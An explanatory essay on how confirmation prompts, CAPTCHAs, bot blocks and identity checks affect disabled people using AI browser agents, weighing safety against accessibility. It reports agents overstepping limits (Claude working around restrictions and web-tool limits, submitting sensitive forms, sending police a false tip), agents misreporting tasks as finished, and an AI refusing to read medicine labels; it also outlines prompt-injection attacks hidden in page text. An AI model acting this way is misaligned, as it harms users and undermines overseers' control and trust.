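# Safety Checks and Accessibility When AI Agents Act for Disabled People

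## Disabled people, AI agents and the checks they meet

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to operate websites and apps on a person's behalf. The person states a goal in ordinary words, such as booking a train or ordering a repeat prescription, and the agent clicks, scrolls and types to carry it out. For most people this is a convenience, but someone who is blind, cannot hold a mouse, or loses track of where they are in a long form may have no other way to use a particular website without asking another person for help. An agent that a disabled person uses in this way is called an assistive agent.

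Assistive agents regularly run into checks. A check, also called "safety friction", is any step that stops an action until a person confirms it, proves they are human or proves who they are. Checks prevent fraud and expensive mistakes. Many also require sight, hearing, dexterity or speed, and users often turn to an agent because they lack one of these. The agent then stops and asks the user to do the part of the task they find hardest.

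### How an agent operates a computer

Agents work in a loop, and Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a developer guide to the company's Claude models, describes a simple version. The model receives a screenshot of a desktop and chooses an action, such as a left click 512 pixels from the left edge and 742 from the top. Ordinary software carries out the click and returns a new screenshot, and the model checks what changed. The cycle repeats until the model responds with text instead of another action.

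On a web page, the agent can also read the accessibility tree, which browsers provide to screen readers. It is a structured list of the page's elements with their names and roles, such as a link called "Pricing" or a text box called "Search docs". In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a companion guide for work inside websites, each element also has a tag, so the model can send a command to click the button tagged ref_4 without working out where it is on the screen. The tag still works if an advert loads and pushes the button down the page, but it stops working when the page changes substantially, and the agent then has to read the tree again. Some content, such as embedded video, never appears in the tree in a useful form, so the agent uses screenshots and coordinates instead.

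*Build agent-friendly websites*, Google guidance by Kulikowski and More, describes agents that combine the accessibility tree with the page's underlying code and a screenshot, because each leaves something out. Google's *Lighthouse agentic browsing scoring*, the notes to a tool that audits web pages, is therefore probably too simple in calling the tree the "primary data model" for agents. For example, a developer can style a plain box to look and behave like a button without marking it as one. A screen reader user may then have no way of knowing that the button exists, but an agent can still spot it in the screenshot. Agents are interesting as assistive technology in large part because they can sometimes get through pages that older tools cannot.

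Outside the browser, assistive software can read the screen and act in other apps through the operating system's accessibility interface. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype agent that eight blind people used for three weeks of ordinary desktop work on Windows. The model received a screenshot and a tree of on-screen controls, and the agent sent clicks and keystrokes through Microsoft UI Automation, the Windows accessibility interface that screen readers also use.

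A confirmation prompt appears after an agent chooses an action and before it carries the action out. Google gives developers a safety system that can mark each proposed action as allowed, needing the user's confirmation, or blocked. OpenAI advises developers to ask for approval before an agent changes anything and to check the saved result afterwards. A model can return several actions at once, such as clicking a box, typing text and pressing Enter, so Anthropic tells developers to put any human confirmation before each action in the batch. A prompt at the end of the batch could arrive after an order has gone through.

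### What an agent offers different users

A screen reader turns the contents of a screen into speech or braille, one item at a time. Experienced users jump between headings and learn dozens of keyboard shortcuts, but they still work through the content in sequence. "It's all linear. Line by line, character by character," a blind IT professional told the American Council of the Blind, as the Agentic AI Foundation reported. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight blind and low-vision people and eight sighted people doing the same 60 everyday computer tasks. The sighted group worked mainly by mouse and the other group mainly by keyboard, generally in longer sequences. Agents point and click as the sighted group does. This spares a blind user from going through the screen item by item, but she cannot easily follow what the agent is doing, which becomes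 a problem as soon as it asks her to approve something.

Shopping shows why a blind person might want an AI agent. An older account on Blind Bargains, a site about technology for blind people, describes a customer trying to order from the grocery service Instacart. The customer could create an account, choose a store and add items to the cart, but could not find a way to remove them with a screen reader. Even a site that works properly may leave out details a blind customer needs. In *Accessibility and the agentic web*, Léonie Watson writes as a blind shopper about a black cotton jumper whose description left unclear whether it was ribbed or plain, and whether it reached the hips or the thighs. She then turned to Innosearch, a shopping service that extracts such details from product pictures and has an agent that customers can question aloud, and found out that the jumper was for men.

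People with low vision often use a magnifier, which enlarges one part of the screen and pushes the rest out of view. They can easily miss an error message or a changed total outside the enlarged part. An agent can read the whole page and report either one.

For people with limited movement, each separate action takes effort. Cosgrave notes in *A Brief Intro to the Accessibility Tree* that some use only a keyboard or voice recognition. Voice control users speak commands such as "click Search", which works badly when a button has no name to speak. Switch access means controlling a device with one or a few buttons, usually by waiting for a moving highlight to reach the wanted item. At one second an item, reaching the sixtieth item on a page takes a minute, though grouping the items shortens the wait. With eye gaze, a camera follows the user's eyes and a steady look counts as a click, so small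 buttons that sit close together cause errors, and long sessions are tiring. An agent lets all these users replace many separate actions with one sentence, which may be slow to write but only has to be written once.

Cognitive disabilities vary too much for a single description. One person needs plain wording, while others need fewer choices at a time, a reminder of the last step, or a form that does not expire while they think. Watson also mentions people overwhelmed by the amount of information on a site and people made sick by constantly moving content. An agent can help by reducing a crowded page to one question, but the person using it may find it difficult to judge whether it has understood the page correctly.

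### Who imposes the checks

The agent's maker imposes two kinds of check. A confirmation prompt asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. A handover stops the agent and requires the user to carry out a step in person. Both protect the user from her own agent, which can go wrong through error or through prompt injection, when it mistakes text in a page or message for instructions from its user. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists several errors: a wrong link, the wrong quantity in the cart, and an order that the user never approved. Google holds the user responsible for all of them, including unexpected purchases. Anthropic trains its models to resist injection and scans page content for it, but still warns developers that Claude sometimes follows instructions it finds on a page.

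Companies set different rules for how their agents handle payment. ChatGPT asks for approval in the chat. Google's agent may ask the user to take over the browser to finalise a payment, and 9to5Google (2026), a news site that follows the company, reported in January that users have to press the buy button themselves. Under Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the agent may not make purchases, even in the mode that skips every approval. The difference between ChatGPT's rule and Google's is one click for a sighted user, but it can determine whether a blind user is able to complete the purchase. She can usually answer a question in a chat, but may have been unable to find the buy button on the shop's own page in the first place.

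Websites use CAPTCHAs, bot blocks and identity checks. A CAPTCHA is a test meant to tell people from automated programs. A bot block refuses traffic that the website classifies as automated, often without a test. Both protect the website and its other customers from programs that copy its content, open fake accounts or buy up scarce stock. Identity checks, such as passwords and one-time codes, mostly protect the account holder. CAPTCHAs and bot blocks are a particular problem for assistive agents because they sort visitors into people and programs, and an assistive agent is a program acting for a person.

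The operating system controls whether a program can act in other apps. On macOS and Android, the user must find the program in the settings and switch the permission on. This protects the device's owner from spyware, since a program with that access can read a bank balance off the screen and press the button to transfer the money. Unlike most of the other checks, this one usually happens only once per program.

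### One grocery order

Suppose a blind woman wants to order her week's shopping from a supermarket whose website she cannot use without help. She tells ChatGPT what she needs, which evening she will be at home and how much she is willing to spend. The checks described below follow OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the help page for an agent that works in a browser on a remote computer. Because the agent does not run on her own computer, it does not need her operating system's permission. An agent that controlled the apps on her Mac would need that permission before the first order.

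Before loading a page, ChatGPT asks whether it may visit the supermarket's site. She has to listen to the address and approve it. The prompt guards against the agent visiting a fake shop or a site named in an injected instruction. She can change the settings so that ChatGPT reviews addresses itself and asks her only about those that seem unsafe. Another setting allows every site, but OpenAI recommends against it.

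The supermarket's website may now block ChatGPT. A bot block offers no test that she could complete to get past it. Websites use these blocks to prevent automated price-copying and mass attempts to log in with stolen passwords, but they can also stop ChatGPT on a site that works normally in the customer's own browser. OpenAI suggests trying another website or opening the page in that browser, but the second option would return her to the site she could not use. A commenter on AppleVis, a forum for blind users of Apple products, expected to order Amazon groceries through ChatGPT agent but could not, and thought that much depended on which websites were on board. ChatGPT agent has since been discontinued, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* page now directs users to its successor, ChatGPT Work, which includes the cloud browser.

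If the site lets the agent in, she must next log in to prove to the supermarket that she is the account holder. OpenAI has her type her password into a separate secure form to keep it from the model. Before the form appears, a second model checks for signs of phishing. She can also inspect a preview of the form and the live page, though this is less useful to someone who cannot see them. The supermarket may then send a one-time code, in case someone has stolen her password. *Broken Access* (2026), a study of sign-in methods with screen readers, found cases in which the screen reader could not speak the code because of the way the authenticator app displayed it. It also found that a screen reader that works only inside the browser cannot read the confirmation message for a physical security key, because the operating system displays that message.

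This step takes less work for the user with Google's agent. With her permission, Gemini in Chrome can have Google's password manager fill in a saved password, which the agent never receives. OpenAI's cloud browser cannot use the passwords saved on her device, but it keeps her logged in afterwards, so she may not need to log in for next week's order.

The login may include a CAPTCHA, which guards against automated logins and fake accounts by asking the user to pick out pictures or, on some sites, type what she hears. The agent hands over to her, and she gets a link to control the remote browser from her phone or computer. OpenAI warned in an earlier version of its help page that a CAPTCHA might end the task. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, from August 2026, the reviewer got past a CAPTCHA by hand after several challenges, but at other times the takeover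 screen froze or the login panel never appeared. The current help page doesn't explain how to take over with a screen reader. If the remote browser reaches her phone only as video, her screen reader will have no text to read.

The agent usually meets no check while filling the basket, although most of the mistakes that matter to her happen at this stage. For example, she asked for six eggs and the agent added six boxes. It also replaced oat milk with almond milk, which she is allergic to.

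The confirmation prompt before payment is her chance to catch this. ChatGPT asks in the chat whether to place the order, even if she has already approved the site, because OpenAI separates permission to visit a website from permission to spend money there. She then has to compare the order with what she wanted, so how well the prompt protects her depends on what it contains. If it showed only the total, she couldn't use it to check the eggs.

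Her bank may then add its own check, as banks in Europe routinely do for online card payments. To guard against the use of a stolen card, it asks her to approve the payment in the bank's app or enter another code. ChatGPT cannot do this for her, so the order waits until she responds in a second app, which may not work well with a screen reader.

She can settle the site approval and the payment question by replying in a chat. The login, the CAPTCHA and the bank send her back to the kind of interface she was trying to avoid, and she can do nothing about the bot block. There are four main views on what should change. The first is that the checks should stay as they are, because agents make mistakes and can fall under an attacker's control, and a criminal's agent looks much like hers. The second is that the agent is her tool, like a screen reader, so a website that would serve her should also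 serve her agent. The third is that recognised assistive tools should be exempt, while the checks stay in force for all other automated traffic. The fourth is that each check should be redesigned so that a disabled person can complete it and it still stops the fraud or mistake it is meant to stop.

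## The case for keeping the checks

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all build checks into their agents because agents make mistakes, attackers can deceive them, and some of the resulting actions cannot be undone. The user is the last person who can stop such an action, so the agent should ask her before taking it. A user who cannot easily see an error on the screen has fewer other chances to notice it, so she would lose the most if the agent stopped asking.

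The evidence that agents err and can be deceived is strong. It is less certain that a prompt lets the user catch the error.

### Mistakes without an attacker

Google warns that Gemini may order the wrong quantity, place orders the user hasn't approved, or report a task as finished when it isn't. A sighted user can glance at the page for an order number, but a blind user who reordered a prescription through the agent may not learn that the order failed until the tablets run out.

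Agents also take actions they shouldn't. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that, on real websites during testing and internal work, Claude ran commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms it should have left alone, worked around restrictions to reach data, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. In one case, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched the description.

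Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the security incidents it had disclosed in July and September. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The cases come from testing and internal work, so they don't show how often an agent would make such errors when ordering someone's groceries. They show that an agent can treat a restriction as an obstacle to its task even when no attacker is involved, and websites have reason to consider this when deciding whether to let agents in.

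The cases also show a weakness in confirmation prompts. A prompt appears only if the system recognises that a step needs one, and an agent that finds another route may never reach that step. Checks are therefore more dependable when ordinary software enforces them than when they depend on the model's judgement. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes both kinds in Google's browser. A fixed list of banking and medical sites triggers a prompt regardless of the model's output. For purchases and messages, Chrome relies partly on models to detect when a prompt is needed, and Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause".

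### Prompt injection

A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page in the same stream of text. It is trained to give the user's words more weight, but no firm boundary separates instructions from information. An attacker can exploit this by putting instructions for the agent in something it will read, such as a product review or an email. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives the example of a to-do list with invisible instructions for Claude to fetch the user's bank statements and copy them into the document. The attacker does not need the user's password, because the agent is already working inside her accounts.

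OpenAI contrasts prompt injection with phishing because the attacker targets the agent in the browser instead of the human. Anthropic says browser agents are especially exposed because any page, advert or embedded document may carry an attack, and because an agent that can fill in forms, click buttons and download files gives the attacker many ways to do harm. Sighted users can't see invisible text either, and a screen reader may even read it aloud. A sighted user's advantage comes afterwards, when she can see that the agent has opened a strange page.

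Models' resistance to attacks has improved quickly. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. When the model worked through a graphical screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. For the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports a success rate below 0.08% in its Chrome extension, based on an internal test that combines attack techniques known to work. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

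OpenAI also describes its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that attacks typed directly into the chat rarely worked, while attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often. An agent on a shopping site faces the second kind. Parker describes automated attack tests at Google but gives no success rate. The companies use different tests, so their figures can't be used to rank one agent against another.

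At a success rate of 0.08%, a company would see about 800 of a million attacks on different users succeed. A single user who met one attack a year would wait more than a thousand years, on average, for one to succeed. For that user, ordinary mistakes are probably the greater danger, and a prompt is useful mainly for catching them. But attackers can try variations against a public product until one works and then place it on many pages, and the Opus 4.6 figures show how much persistence can help. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

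### What agents must confirm, hand over or refuse

The companies insist most on confirmation before actions that are hard to undo. An agent cannot recall an email, and money sent to a fraudster may never be recovered. OpenAI requires confirmation for actions that could be hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal, account or other real-world commitment. Google and Anthropic use different criteria, according to the companies' guides from the second half of 2026.

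| Action | OpenAI: ChatGPT cloud browser | Google: Gemini in Chrome | Anthropic: Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a new site | Asks, unless the user changes the setting | Asks before the task starts, and before highly sensitive financial or health sites | Depends on the mode; asks before financial sites |
| Logging in | User types the password into a secure form | Asks to use the password manager | 1Password can fill in the password |
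| Creating an account | Asks | May hand over | Refuses |
| Paying | Asks | May hand over | Refuses |
| Submitting a form | Asks if the result is a commitment or hard to reverse | Asks | Depends on the mode; asks before entering sensitive information |
| Deleting data permanently | Asks | Asks | Asks in every mode |

Users can change some of these rules. OpenAI's setting for site access does not affect whether users must approve payments and other commitments. Claude users can approve every action, have Claude screen its own actions, or skip approvals. Even if they skip approvals, Anthropic requires Claude to ask before it deletes data permanently, gives another service access, changes permission settings or enters sensitive information. They cannot lift the bans on purchases and new accounts. Google lets users turn browsing off or withdraw the permission to sign in, but lists no setting that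 skips the other confirmations.

OpenAI offers a Lockdown Mode that administrators of business, education and healthcare accounts can switch on to add restrictions.

The rules have loosened within months. At its launch, ChatGPT's cloud browser stopped whenever a site required a login or a payment, according to an earlier OpenAI help page. By November it could log in and pay with the user's involvement. In August Anthropic still barred Claude from deleting files permanently, but it now allows this with explicit permission. The older ChatGPT agent refused bank transfers outright and required "active supervision" for sending email, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI's new agent for ChatGPT*. Better resistance to attack could explain the loosening, but so could competition for customers. Either way, the companies do not treat any particular rule as permanent.

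### The user as the last safeguard

The companies have also begun to replace the user's approval with automatic review for routine steps. In its side panel, Claude now screens its own actions by default and asks the user only when it detects a problem. Chrome uses a second model, which Parker describes, called the User Alignment Critic. The main model proposes an action, and the critic approves or rejects it depending on whether it serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives only a description of the action, so hidden text on the page cannot reach it directly. If it rejects several actions in a row, the agent can return control to the user.

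If software can review actions in this way, the best reason for the companies to keep asking the user is that she has information that neither model has. Suppose the grocery shopper from the previous section never told her agent about her almond allergy. A critic that compares the action with her stated goal might approve almond milk as a reasonable substitute for oat milk, and only she would know to refuse it.

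Google's guide to its Gemini Spark agent, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, calls active supervision the most important protection against risk. The agent can run tasks on a schedule, but the guide advises against scheduling sensitive ones because a user who is offline may be unable to stop a mistake. Anthropic holds users responsible for what Claude does in the browser, including whether it follows a website's rules on automated access. Users who are held responsible for an action have a fair claim to be asked about it beforehand.

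This argument is especially strong for someone who cannot see the screen. A sighted user may notice the almond milk in the basket while the agent is still working. A blind user may depend on the prompt before payment, and if that fails, she learns of the mistake when the delivery arrives. She may then have to fix it on the website she was trying to avoid, where she could face the same problem as the Instacart customer who could add items but not remove them. Blind people who have tried agents have asked for confirmation before important steps.

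### Carers and shared devices

Some disabled people also face danger from people they depend on. England's Care Act 2014 counts theft, fraud, pressure over money and misuse of money or property as financial abuse. A carer who does someone's shopping or helps with their phone may have the chance to do any of these.

An agent could make such abuse easier, because a carer who knows the passcode to the user's phone can type a request without learning how any of the user's accounts work. ChatGPT's cloud browser stays logged in between tasks, and Gemini Spark, when it works through the user's own browser, can reach every site where the user is signed in. A confirmation prompt gives little protection, because the carer can approve it. A fingerprint or a code from the bank gives better protection, as long as the carer does not also control the device that receives the code. The risk of abuse by carers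 is therefore a much stronger argument for identity checks than for confirmation prompts.

Even an identity check can put a user at risk if they cannot complete it alone. A blind woman who cannot log in by herself may ask her carer to type the password or read out the code, which gives the carer what a thief would need to get into her account.

### What websites are guarding against

Preventing account theft is one of the most important reasons websites use checks. Because many people reuse passwords, attackers take passwords stolen from one website and have a program try them on others. If one password in a thousand works, a million attempts open a thousand accounts. A CAPTCHA or a bot block makes each attempt slower or more expensive. Similar programs buy up concert tickets for resale, open fake accounts to collect introductory offers, and make small purchases to find out which stolen card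 numbers still work. Disabled customers, like everyone else, lose money and miss out on tickets because of these programs.

A website's operator can see a program's request but not the person behind it. If a shop admitted every program presented as serving a disabled customer, attackers would present their programs the same way. Criminals already use a similar disguise for malware that abuses the accessibility interface on phones.

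The need to protect against fraud doesn't justify bot blocks that have other causes. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) lists two causes besides security. A website may mistake an agent for a program that copies its content, or a company may choose to keep agents out. The first is an error in the protection, and the second may be commercial, since a shop that earns money from adverts wants people to look at them.

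### Whether the user can judge the prompt

The argument for confirmation prompts depends on the user being able to tell a good request from a bad one, and the companies' advice for doing so often relies on sight. OpenAI tells users to check website addresses, sign-in previews and screenshots, but a blind user can't check a screenshot unless something describes it. Anthropic tells users to stop the task if Claude opens unexpected websites, but someone listening to the screen one item at a time may notice this late. A person with a cognitive disability may hear every word of a prompt and still be unsure whether the action is right.

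For any user, an agent that writes its own confirmation prompt can also repeat its mistake there. If it has put six boxes of eggs in the basket instead of six eggs, it may ask the shopper to approve "six eggs", and she will say yes. A sighted user can check the prompt against the basket on the page, but a user who cannot read the basket may have only the agent's description, which might be deliberately false after a successful prompt injection.

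Defenders of the checks can reply that an imperfect prompt is better than none, because it gives the user time to ask for the full order and refuse if the answer is unclear. This is reasonable when prompts are rare and detailed. It is less convincing when they are frequent, because people who face many prompts tend to approve them without reading. The objection applies to prompts in their present form, and it would matter less if they took quantities and prices directly from the shop's order data.

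### One rule, unequal effort

None of the three companies' guides to these browser agents has a separate rule for disabled users, and the same rule can mean much more work for some people than for others. Suppose a form takes 30 actions and Claude asks before each one. A person who can approve with a mouse in one second spends half a minute on approvals, while a switch user who needs ten seconds to reach the button spends five minutes. Claude's other modes reduce this work, but a user who picks one to save effort gives up some supervision that others can keep easily.

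Advice to avoid risky sites can also put blind people at a disadvantage. Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome to manage financial accounts, handle legal documents or process medical information. A sighted person who follows the advice does those tasks herself. A blind person whose clinic has an unusable website may have to ask someone else, which replaces the risk of an agent's mistake with the risk of giving another person her password and medical history. A fair comparison has to include this second risk, which is missing from the companies' figures on prompt injection.

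Supporters of uniform rules can answer that disabled users may also face greater danger from errors. Removing prompts for them alone would take protection from people who may find errors hardest to notice and correct. It would also require the company to learn which users are disabled, and many would rather not disclose that. These are good reasons to keep asking the user to decide before money leaves her account.

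They are weaker reasons for making her carry out the decision by hand. Google's agent can require the user to press the buy button in person. This has one advantage over a reply in the chat, which is that the user sees the shop's own page and does not have to trust the agent's account of it. A blind shopper who cannot read that page does not get this benefit.

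## The case for treating the agent as the user's own assistive tool

When a blind customer buys something with a screen reader, she often gives a command and the software activates the button it has just read out. The shop and the bank both treat her, not the software, as the one who placed the order.

The argument for treating an assistive agent as the user's own tool starts with the screen reader. A screen reader's actions count as its user's because the program carries out her decisions. An assistive agent also carries out her decisions, although it needs fewer instructions along the way. On this view, a website that blocks the agent also blocks its user, and a developer that stops the agent halfway through a purchase prevents her from doing something other customers can do.

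The argument implies that websites should serve a disabled user's agent as they would serve her. It also implies that the agent's makers should not force her through confirmation prompts and handovers she doesn't want, since a screen reader passes on her button presses without requiring her to approve them first.

### Tool or third party

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity has tested the comparison. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an agent that can shop on Amazon. The digital rights group EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity, describes how Comet works. The browser and its assistant run on the customer's own computer. Only the browser contacts Amazon, and the customer's password stays on her device. Perplexity's servers receive her instructions and some information about the page, and determine which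 actions to take.

The visit reaches Amazon from the customer's browser, as it would if she used a screen reader. But the agent sends the page to a company that works out the next click, which a screen reader does not do. ChatGPT's cloud browser is even less like a screen reader because it runs on a remote computer.

In August 2026, a US appeals court found that the user accesses Amazon with the AI agent's help as a tool, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. The court disagreed with the News/Media Alliance, a trade group for publishers that had sided with Amazon. The Alliance treated the agent as a third party, arguing that customers cannot "pass along" their right to enter password-protected pages to a company that the website has told to stay out.

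The American Civil Liberties Union's *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* warned that Amazon's reasoning could also cover screen readers, browser extensions that change text spacing, and popup blockers that protect people with photosensitive epilepsy. All of them automatically process pages that a website has sent to a logged-in user. This is a good reason not to restrict programs just because they are automated, but a rule could still, for instance, distinguish programs that change how a page appears from programs that decide what to do on it.

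### Independence and interdependence

Disabled people's organisations have long rejected the idea that independence means doing things without help. In their view, a person who hands a whole task to a machine is not necessarily less independent than one who does it herself. *Rethinking Interdependence in HCI* (Yildiz and Gerling, 2026) traces this view to the Independent Living Movement of the mid-twentieth century, which defined independence as control over one's own life with the necessary support. The paper also cites research in which professionals tended to judge independence by self-care, while disabled people judged it by who made the decisions.

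In *Interdependence as a Frame for Assistive Technology Research and Design* (2018), Bennett, Brady and Branham proposed interdependence to designers of assistive technology as a complement to independence. Interdependence draws attention to the access people create together, and to the disabled person's own part in creating it, which others often underrate.

The grocery shopper contributes a great deal by planning the meals, setting the budget, remembering the allergy and questioning the agent about what it has found. A handover that makes her press the buy button herself implies that the physical act is the part that matters. Asking her to confirm her decision is easier to defend, because she and the agent have to share information to work together. Interdependence is therefore a stronger argument against compulsory handovers than against compulsory confirmations.

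Yildiz and Gerling also report a worry within the disability movement that talk of interdependence can hide the difference between everyone's reliance on others and the dependence forced on disabled people. Agents could add to this forced dependence, because a user who has no other way to shop must accept whatever payment rules the maker sets, and can't shop at all if the maker discontinues the agent.

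### The dignity of risk

The strongest support for letting users turn prompts off comes from *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (Perske, 1972), an article about people with intellectual disabilities, written in the vocabulary of its time. It describes a study tour of Sweden and Denmark. Youth clubs in Stockholm took members to an unfamiliar part of the city and expected them to find their own way home. In Örebro, a 19-year-old with Down's syndrome operated a punch press that could have crushed his hand. Perske, who ran a disability association in Omaha, wrote that "there can be a dehumanizing indignity in safety" and concluded that overprotection stunts people's development and lowers them in the eyes of others.

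Perske wanted disabled people to have a "fair and prudent share" of ordinary risk, judged by what other people face. For example, he objected that some local governments required an outside fire escape and special wiring when a small group of disabled people moved into a two-storey house, but not when a family of the same size did.

Confirmation prompts apply to every user, so they are not special rules of this kind, but they affect users unequally. A sighted shopper who finds the prompts tiresome can close the agent and buy directly from the shop, where the agent's maker has no control. A blind shopper who cannot use the shop's website has to go through the agent and its prompts. If sighted people may risk buying the wrong eggs with one click, she has a fair claim to take a similar risk with an agent. Meadours, a disabled self-advocate, and Gaventa argue more generally in *Dignity of Risk*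 that families and policymakers can be so eager to protect disabled people that they take away important choices.

Dignity of risk is a limited argument against checks. A club member in Stockholm knew he was alone in a strange district, but a user may never have heard of prompt injection and cannot see it happen, so she can accept that risk only if somebody has explained it. The idea also concerns risks to oneself, so it doesn't justify a website dropping a check that protects other customers' accounts.

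One of Perske's examples suggests a way to keep a warning and remove the barrier. Fifteen deaf young men with intellectual disabilities worked on heavy lathes in a Swedish workshop. Other workers could hear when a machine was about to break, and the foreman taught the deaf men to spot this by sight rather than keeping them off the machines.

### Support with decisions

Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else. Legal capacity means holding rights and duties and being able to exercise them, for example by signing a contract or opening a bank account. States must give disabled people access to any support they need to exercise this capacity.

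In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN committee that oversees the convention distinguishes supported from substitute decision-making. In substitute decision-making, a court or another authority takes the decision away from the person, and someone else makes it based on what they believe is best for her. In supported decision-making, others may help her understand the choice or communicate it, but she makes the decision herself, according to her own will and preferences. The committee includes among her rights the "right to take risks and make mistakes".

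By this standard, a compulsory confirmation can be a form of support. One of the committee's examples is requiring banks to give information in a format the customer understands. A prompt that read out the quantities and prices in plain words would do the same for a grocery order. But if the user can't understand or answer the prompt, she can't make the decision at all. A rule that an agent may never buy anything comes closer to deciding for her, although it applies to all users and takes away none of her legal rights.

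The committee also calls planning in advance an important form of support. This is relevant to standing permission, which is approval given once for a class of future actions within stated limits. A man whose speech becomes unclear when he is tired could approve a weekly order, up to a fixed price, in the morning instead of answering prompts in the evening. The committee adds that the person should decide when an advance instruction takes effect and when it ends, so he would need an easy way to cancel.

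Article 12 is compatible with checks on agents. The committee wants safeguards against deception and manipulation by supporters. It also wants third parties to be able to verify a supporter's identity and to challenge a supporter who seems to be acting against the person's wishes. By the same reasoning, a shop could fairly ask whose agent it is dealing with, or query an order for six boxes of eggs. Such a check would test whether the agent is following her wishes, not whether she is competent to have them. The convention binds states, and the committee had human supporters in mind, so this is an analogy and not a legal claim against OpenAI or a supermarket.

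### Relatives, strangers and agents

For many people, the alternative to an agent is another person. A blind woman might give her daughter the password to her supermarket account, or ask a neighbour to read out a letter from the bank. She can also send a picture to strangers. *The Care Work of Access* (Bennett, Rosner and Taylor, 2020) mentions VizWiz, a service through which blind people photographed things for an algorithm or a paid online worker to describe.

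She gives up some privacy under each arrangement. The UN committee notes that people who make decisions for a disabled person usually gain access to a wide range of personal information, and it requires supporters to respect that person's privacy fully. A daughter with the password can see past orders and log in again next month. A stranger may see only one screen, but she cannot easily find out who they are or what they have written down. Comet may send her instructions, information from the page and relevant browsing history to Perplexity's servers. Which is worst depends on what she wants to keep private and from whom. For example, she might want to keep a pregnancy test from her daughter but not from a company, and her savings from a company but not from her daughter.

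An agent protects her privacy from curious relatives only if she can rely on it without their help. SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026) quotes two people from a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind. One used AI to read tax forms that a screen reader could not, and a human check found errors that would have caused serious filing mistakes. The other asked an AI tool about a tube of skin medication, and it gave the dose as four chewable tablets, twice a day. That person now intends to confirm such things with a human every time. Both had to let somebody else see the document or label, or expected to in future, so the AI gave them little extra privacy.

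Human helpers also notice things nobody asked them to look for. A daughter, for example, would probably have remembered the almond allergy. Bennett, Rosner and Taylor spent about three hours with each of three pairs of people with different levels of sight, as they shopped, threw a ball or prepared for an event. The pairs constantly adjusted to each other in ways that went beyond finishing the task. The researchers imagine a navigation aid that announces a user's friend as a "passerby" and suggests a faster route while the two are out for a stroll.

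But human helpers also take over. In the same study, well-meaning help sometimes turned the disabled person into a mere recipient and hid the work she was doing. A user can make an agent start again ten times without worrying about trying its patience or seeming ungrateful.

### Reading, dictating and choosing

How closely an agent resembles a screen reader depends on what the agent is doing. An agent that reads a supermarket's web page aloud is very similar to one. It places no order and changes nothing in the account, so a supermarket that would let the user read the page has little reason to refuse the agent, unless it suspects large-scale copying.

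The agent is less faithful to the page, however. A screen reader speaks the text in the page's code and lets its user decide what to skip, whereas a language model makes that decision for her. *Accessibility and AI* (Kroes, 2026) points out that a model may also give different answers when somebody asks the same question ten times. *Native Speakers* (Lamb, 2026) describes a blind developer who built a tool with AI feedback at every step. When he demonstrated it, a sighted colleague told him that the screen cut off the bottom half of the letters. The AI had been able to see this throughout but had never mentioned it.

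A language model may also refuse to read a text. Lamb reports that safety rules stopped a woman from using AI to read her husband's medicine labels, and argues that the danger came from the refusal. The survey answer about the chewable tablets shows that an AI's reading can be dangerous too. A better response would give the label word for word and mark any unclear parts.

Suppose a man who cannot use his hands dictates his name, address and symptoms, and an agent enters them in a clinic's form. He has decided every answer, and anyone can compare what he said with what the form contains. The agent is working much like voice control, even if it occasionally picks the wrong box. The comparison fails when the form requires something he has not dictated, such as a choice between two clinics or a declaration that he has read the terms. Voice control would leave the box empty until he spoke, whereas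 an agent may fill it in with a guess. If the agent asks him instead, it is still working as his tool.

Choosing a product is different. Watson, the blind shopper who found out from Innosearch that her jumper was for men, can ask Innosearch's agent to filter the results, exclude certain shops and put a chosen size in her basket, but she still picks the jumper herself. If she asked an agent to find a warm jumper for under £40 and buy it, the agent would reject dozens of jumpers without her ever hearing them described. No screen reader does this, though a personal shopper does, and the purchase is still the customer's only because she authorised it.

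The agent therefore stops working like a screen reader when it chooses among options that the user has not heard. A confirmation prompt then helps, because it may be how the user first learns what she is about to buy. Watson herself accepts that Innosearch's agent cannot complete the checkout, and calls this a reasonable limit for security reasons. But with that limit, someone who cannot use the checkout page would be unable to finish the purchase.

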